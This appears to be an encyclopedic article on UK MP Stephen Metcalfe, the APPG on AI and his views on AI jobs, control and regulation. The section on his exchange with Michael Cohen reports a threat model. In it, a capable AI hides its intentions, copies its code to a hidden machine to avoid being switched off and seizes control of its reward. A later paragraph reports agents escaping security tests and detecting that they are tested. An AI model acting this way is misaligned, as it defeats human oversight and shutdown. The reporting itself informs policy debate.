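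The bill most likely to have been influenced by APPG AI is one on AI regulation from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had been a vice-chair of the group for five years. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023) records its introduction on 22 November 2023. The bill would have created an authority to coordinate regulators, but it fell at the 2024 election. The group may have had little to do with it, since Holmes had also worked on technology in several other settings.

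The group had contacts in government. Viscount Camrose, whom the register lists as a vice-chair for a single day in February 2023, was the minister for AI a year later. But the same few parliamentarians sat on several bodies that were asking for similar things, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of any one body. Clement-Jones, for instance, had chaired a Lords select committee on AI in 2017 and 2018.

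### An older model

Metcalfe also chaired the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which is an all-party group despite its name, not a select committee. It dates from 1939, covers all of science and mostly arranges discussions. Scientific societies, universities and companies subscribe to it, so it too gives paying members access to politicians, but it has more of them than APPG AI and their interests are more varied. APPG AI covers a single subject on which government policy is still unsettled, so it is more useful to a legislator and it matters more who funds it.

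### The group since Metcalfe

APPGs lapse when Parliament is dissolved, and members have to form them again. APPG AI held its first annual meeting of the new Parliament on 21 October 2024. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP elected that July who had worked on AI ethics, took Metcalfe's place alongside Clement-Jones.

The format has changed little. APPG AI's *AI and Government* (2025) reports a session on where officials should stop relying on AI and decide for themselves. APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025) records an event in March 2025 with privacy specialists from BT and GE HealthCare. The best-known guest, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave evidence on 26 January 2026. According to APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), the other guests that day were professors from Cambridge and Strathclyde, a partner at Osborne Clarke and the chief AI officer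 of IFS, a software company. CMS, still on the advisory board, sent representatives and published its own account, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The group scheduled meetings for the rest of 2026 on AI growth zones (areas set aside for data centres and related investment), dependence on American technology, young people's views, driverless vehicles and the use of AI in the welfare system. Its advisory board now has 20 members, including Meta and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

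In the 2026–27 brochure APPG AI names two honorary vice-chairs, Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin. Metcalfe is not listed in any role.

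## What he said about AI: jobs, control and regulation

Metcalfe was optimistic about AI throughout his time in Parliament. He became less afraid that it would take his constituents' jobs, his concern about its extreme dangers varied, and by the end of 2023 he opposed an early AI law. He wrote a few short articles about AI, but most of his recorded views come from his questions to witnesses during the Science Committee's 2023 inquiry into the governance of AI. These questions are an imperfect guide to his beliefs, because an MP may raise a worry only to hear the witness's response, but he also gave his own opinion several times.

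### Jobs

In *We must reshape the national education system to accommodate AI skills*, an article for The House magazine, Metcalfe (2019) listed "technological unemployment" among the risks that experts had described to him. He sounded less worried on 25 January 2023, at the inquiry's first public hearing. He said he had started APPG AI because of talk that AI would replace people, including his constituents, but that six or seven years on, "we have not really seen any impact" (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said AI had helped people do their jobs rather than doing the jobs for them.

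Metcalfe asked for an example of replacement. Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher in engineering science at Oxford, could think of none involving people, so he offered horses, whose work the combustion engine took over. Metcalfe replied that people are "a bit more flexible". Cohen agreed, and said that was why AI had not replaced them yet. He did not expect AI to encroach on their work gradually, and if he was right, several years of little change would not help predict what came next.

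The other witness, Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, had co-written a well-known 2013 forecast of which occupations computers could take over. He agreed that AI was then better thought of as augmenting workers than replacing them, and recalled the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's failed 2016 prediction that radiologists would be out of work within six years. But he also gave an example of replacement, saying that brands were now paying for digital fashion models. People had laughed when his forecast gave fashion models a 98% chance of being automatable.

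Metcalfe's description was fair for January 2023, when ChatGPT was eight weeks old. Research published in 2025 supports it for most workers but not for the youngest. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to do a task outright and were not visible where it mostly assists, a distinction Metcalfe had drawn.

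The American result might partly have other causes, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Even so, it suggests that replacement may begin with employers hiring fewer beginners, which is harder to notice than redundancies. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, which can finish much longer tasks without help.

Metcalfe had not ruled out replacement. After the committee visited Surrey University in spring 2023, his website, Stephen Metcalfe MP, quoted him as saying that AI could change society in ways ranging "from domination and replacement to enhancement and augmentation". He also toured Amazon's site at Tilbury, a large local employer, on behalf of APPG AI. In an undated post on his website, he praised technology that helped the Tilbury site deliver over a million parcels a day, but his published comments do not mention how the technology affected the number of jobs there.

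### The exchange with Michael Cohen

Cohen came to the January hearing mainly to discuss existential risk from AI, the risk that very capable AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. He compared training an AI system to training a dog with treats. The dog obeys to get the treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard it no longer has to. A bear would probably take the treats by force. In the same way, Cohen argued, an AI system far more capable than people and built to obtain as much reward as possible would do best by seizing control of the reward itself. It would then put all the energy it could into protecting that control, leaving none for people. He limited this warning to systems that make long-term plans and did not apply it to those that only make predictions.

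Metcalfe joined in when the discussion reached black boxes. He accepted that it was very difficult to make such a system explainable, and suggested checking whether its results were repeatable or predictable instead. He added that nothing about AI was artificial or intelligent. Then he turned to what he called Cohen's "Terminator" plot and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?"

"Today, absolutely," Cohen said. But he added that a system much smarter than people in every field would presumably avoid raising any alarm while people could still switch it off. If he were such a system, he said, he might start by going online and copying his code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe did not want to "go down that rabbit hole too much" because he thought it "an unrealistic scenario", and he asked again about repeatability.

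He gave no reason for calling it unrealistic. Cohen had answered his question directly, and the answer was about future systems, so the limits of existing ones did not refute it. Metcalfe could have argued that such systems were a long way off, since Cohen saw only a small chance of them within five years and thought they might take another 60. Osborne, who spoke next, endorsed everything Cohen had said.

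Metcalfe's alternative, testing for repeatability, deserves more attention than it got. An engineer gives a system the same task, or many similar ones, and checks that the results are consistent and correct. Nobody has to understand how the system works. People judge many medicines and machines this way, and the test would reveal an AI system that gave different answers to identical job applications.

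Cohen thought repeatability was worth having but would not reveal a catastrophic danger. He argued that a system that cannot yet take control passes the tests because it gets its reward by doing what people want, but that it behaves quite differently once it can take control. Good test results before that point are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. He preferred rules on how developers design systems, including limits on agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world.

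A later witness that morning, Manish Patel of the healthcare AI company Jiva.ai, described another company's program that had seemed excellent at detecting breast cancer in scans. An analysis of its reasoning showed that it was reading the diagnosis from letters in the corner of the image, so it could have passed a repeatability test on those scans every time.

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 have strengthened Cohen's side of the argument. During security tests, agents have broken into real computer systems outside the test and communicated through unapproved channels. Some models' output also mentions that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. None of these agents had the general superiority over people that Cohen described, and none came close to being impossible to switch off. But operators cannot count on noticing a problem in time to switch a system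 off.

### Did he change his mind about the danger?

Later on 25 January, Metcalfe told the second panel that he did not "necessarily buy into" a future in which machines take over. He said "we obviously need some form of regulation" to make sure that it did not happen.

Four weeks later, Metcalfe raised much the same danger himself. At the hearing on 22 February, recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told witnesses from Microsoft, Google and BT that science fiction tends to become fact. They had spoken of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person supervises the system. Metcalfe objected that an AI might decide "we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they were in the way of its task. He asked what thinking was going on about how to prevent that, so that legislators could use it.

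In reply, Hugh Milward of Microsoft recommended lasting principles like those that the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry had drawn up for human embryo research. Jen Gennai of Google mentioned planning for different scenarios, and Adrian Joseph of BT spoke of international cooperation. None of them described a way to stop a system from doing what Metcalfe had suggested. When his Conservative colleague Katherine Fletcher asked about long-term planning algorithms, Milward said he did not know what they were.

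Cohen's evidence may have affected Metcalfe more than he showed at the time. He may also have been thinking further ahead, since he spoke in February of what people might regret in 50 years. Either way, he had come to think the danger worth raising with the companies, though he never said it was likely.

He also became less sure of his claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, which he had stated as fact in January. On 8 November, a week after the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he described it as something people had said over the years and asked whether it was still true, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He also asked whether AI might become sentient. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit for the prime minister, answered that nobody knew how to make a machine conscious, but people did know how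 to make one intelligent. He pointed out that whether a killer robot was sentient would make no difference to its victim.

### How much regulation?

Before 2023 Metcalfe favoured light regulation of AI. In the article *Parliamentary Tech Champion*, published two months before ChatGPT appeared, he welcomed a government paper on regulating AI and found it promising that ministers saw the "significance of not interfering too much with innovation" (Metcalfe, 2022).

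He wanted people to be able to see what AI systems were doing. At the UK Internet Governance Forum on 1 November, probably in 2022, he chaired a panel on transparency with speakers from Twitter, Deloitte and the Tony Blair Institute. They discussed how old or inaccurate data can lead to biased decisions. "We have to take control of it", he said of AI in a statement on the Stephen Metcalfe MP website, but he did not say who should do so or with what powers.

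His questions in early 2023 were mostly practical. In January he asked whether existing regulators had the expertise and staff to oversee AI, and whether one body should be responsible for all of it. Patel said that the medicines regulator, which he knew best, had the expertise but too few people. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, preferred to keep several regulators as long as they left no gaps in oversight. In February Metcalfe asked whether transparency would force developers to give away trade secrets. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt thought it would not, because a developer could describe what an algorithm does, or show how it performs against set benchmarks, without revealing how it had been refined.

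By November he had doubts about new laws. He told Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, that he was no longer sure there was "complete agreement" on the need to legislate. He cited Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told the committee during its visit to America in September that almost all the necessary regulation already existed. Metcalfe also said that AI was a tool and not an end in itself.

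He went further on 13 December, when Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said the government was right to leave an AI bill out of the King's Speech, which lists the laws it plans for the coming session. "Everyone has been running around going, 'Legislate, legislate', but what?" he asked, and complained that people were not giving an answer (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

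Metcalfe's own committee had recommended a narrow bill, and Greg Clark, the committee's chair, opened the same hearing by asking Donelan why she would not introduce it. Metcalfe did not explain what he thought was wrong with the proposal. He did see merit in sorting AI tools by their level of risk, as the European Union was planning to do, but Donelan called that "quite a blunt tool".

Neither ChatGPT nor the summit fully explains these changes. Metcalfe spoke of a need for regulation soon after ChatGPT came out, but within a year he was again wary of legislating. He said the American visit, which came before the summit, had influenced him.

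### Schools and a more sceptical public

Metcalfe's most consistent theme was public understanding of AI. In his 2019 article, he argued that not every child needed to become a good coder, just as not every driver needs to be a mechanic, but that everyone needed a sense of what AI can and cannot do. He also thought AI could reduce teachers' workload, change how schools assess pupils and offer more flexible ways to learn. He warned of bias, misuse of data and the risk that only wealthier people would have access, but expected the benefits to "far outweigh the downsides".

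In *Why we need to get AI right from the start*, an article for the New Statesman, Metcalfe (2020) used the pandemic to illustrate AI's limits. He described how online retail and marketing algorithms, trained on data from before the crisis, failed when customers suddenly wanted different things, and experts had to correct them. He took this as proof that a human should stay in the loop. He also noted that some families had coped much better than others with online lessons, and called for education about AI that reached every citizen.

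He returned to the subject repeatedly in 2023. He wanted the public to hear the case for live facial recognition as well as against it, and gave the example of finding an abducted child in a football crowd. He said he was not proposing to roll the technology out. In November he asked Mian whether people should have a right to know when a service uses AI. Mian said officials had not "thought deeply" about it, and that AI was already part of so many products that it mattered more whether the results were trustworthy.

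A week later Metcalfe asked in the Commons what the government was doing to make people aware of AI's effects and that not all content is what it seems. Saqib Bhatti, the junior technology minister, mentioned the publicity around the summit in his reply, but no public information campaign (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023).

He tried again with Donelan in December, this time with elections in mind, asking how to create "a more sceptical public who do not believe everything they see or hear". Donelan warned that people who become too suspicious may stop following the news altogether, and pointed to work on media literacy under the new Online Safety Act. Voters who doubt everything may also dismiss a genuine recording, so they need some way to tell which sources to trust. He did not propose one until the following February, when he suggested to Bhatti at APPG AI that some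 kind of body might check information.

### The committee's reports and the law

The inquiry produced an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. Both present the views of the committee as a whole. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the interim report set out twelve challenges for policymakers, including bias, black boxes, jobs and existential risk. It also warned that regulation might fall irretrievably behind the technology, according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023).

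The committee broadly supported the government's plan to work through existing regulators, but it wanted a narrowly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech. Ministers had already said in their March white paper that they would legislate, when parliamentary time allowed, to make regulators take account of common principles such as safety, transparency and fairness.

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no such bill. Mian told the committee the next day that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark doubted this because Parliament was already giving new powers to the media and competition regulators, and he thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if no other regulator needed them. He asked whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, and Mian could not tell him.

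In December, Donelan argued mainly that legislation would be too slow. She said a new law takes about a year and developers would release their next models within six months, so it was quicker to have the new AI Safety Institute test them. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. When Clark asked how a one-clause bill on the principles could stifle innovation, she replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone. This did not really answer him, because the government could have tested models and passed a short bill at the same time. She also declined to commit to a formal published review of gaps in regulators' powers, saying the technology was changing too fast for a single review to stay useful.

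The final report came out just before Parliament was dissolved. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records the committee's view that regulating AI sector by sector was still right. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved too weak. It also called for stronger testing of the output of AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. This testing proposal is close to what Metcalfe had suggested to Cohen, and Cohen's objection applies to it too.

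Labour won the election that July and promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened some limits on fully automated decisions and required ministers to report on AI and copyright. The Act did not create a general AI law, so at the start of 2026 Britain still relied mainly on existing regulators and their existing powers, the approach Metcalfe had defended in December 2023.
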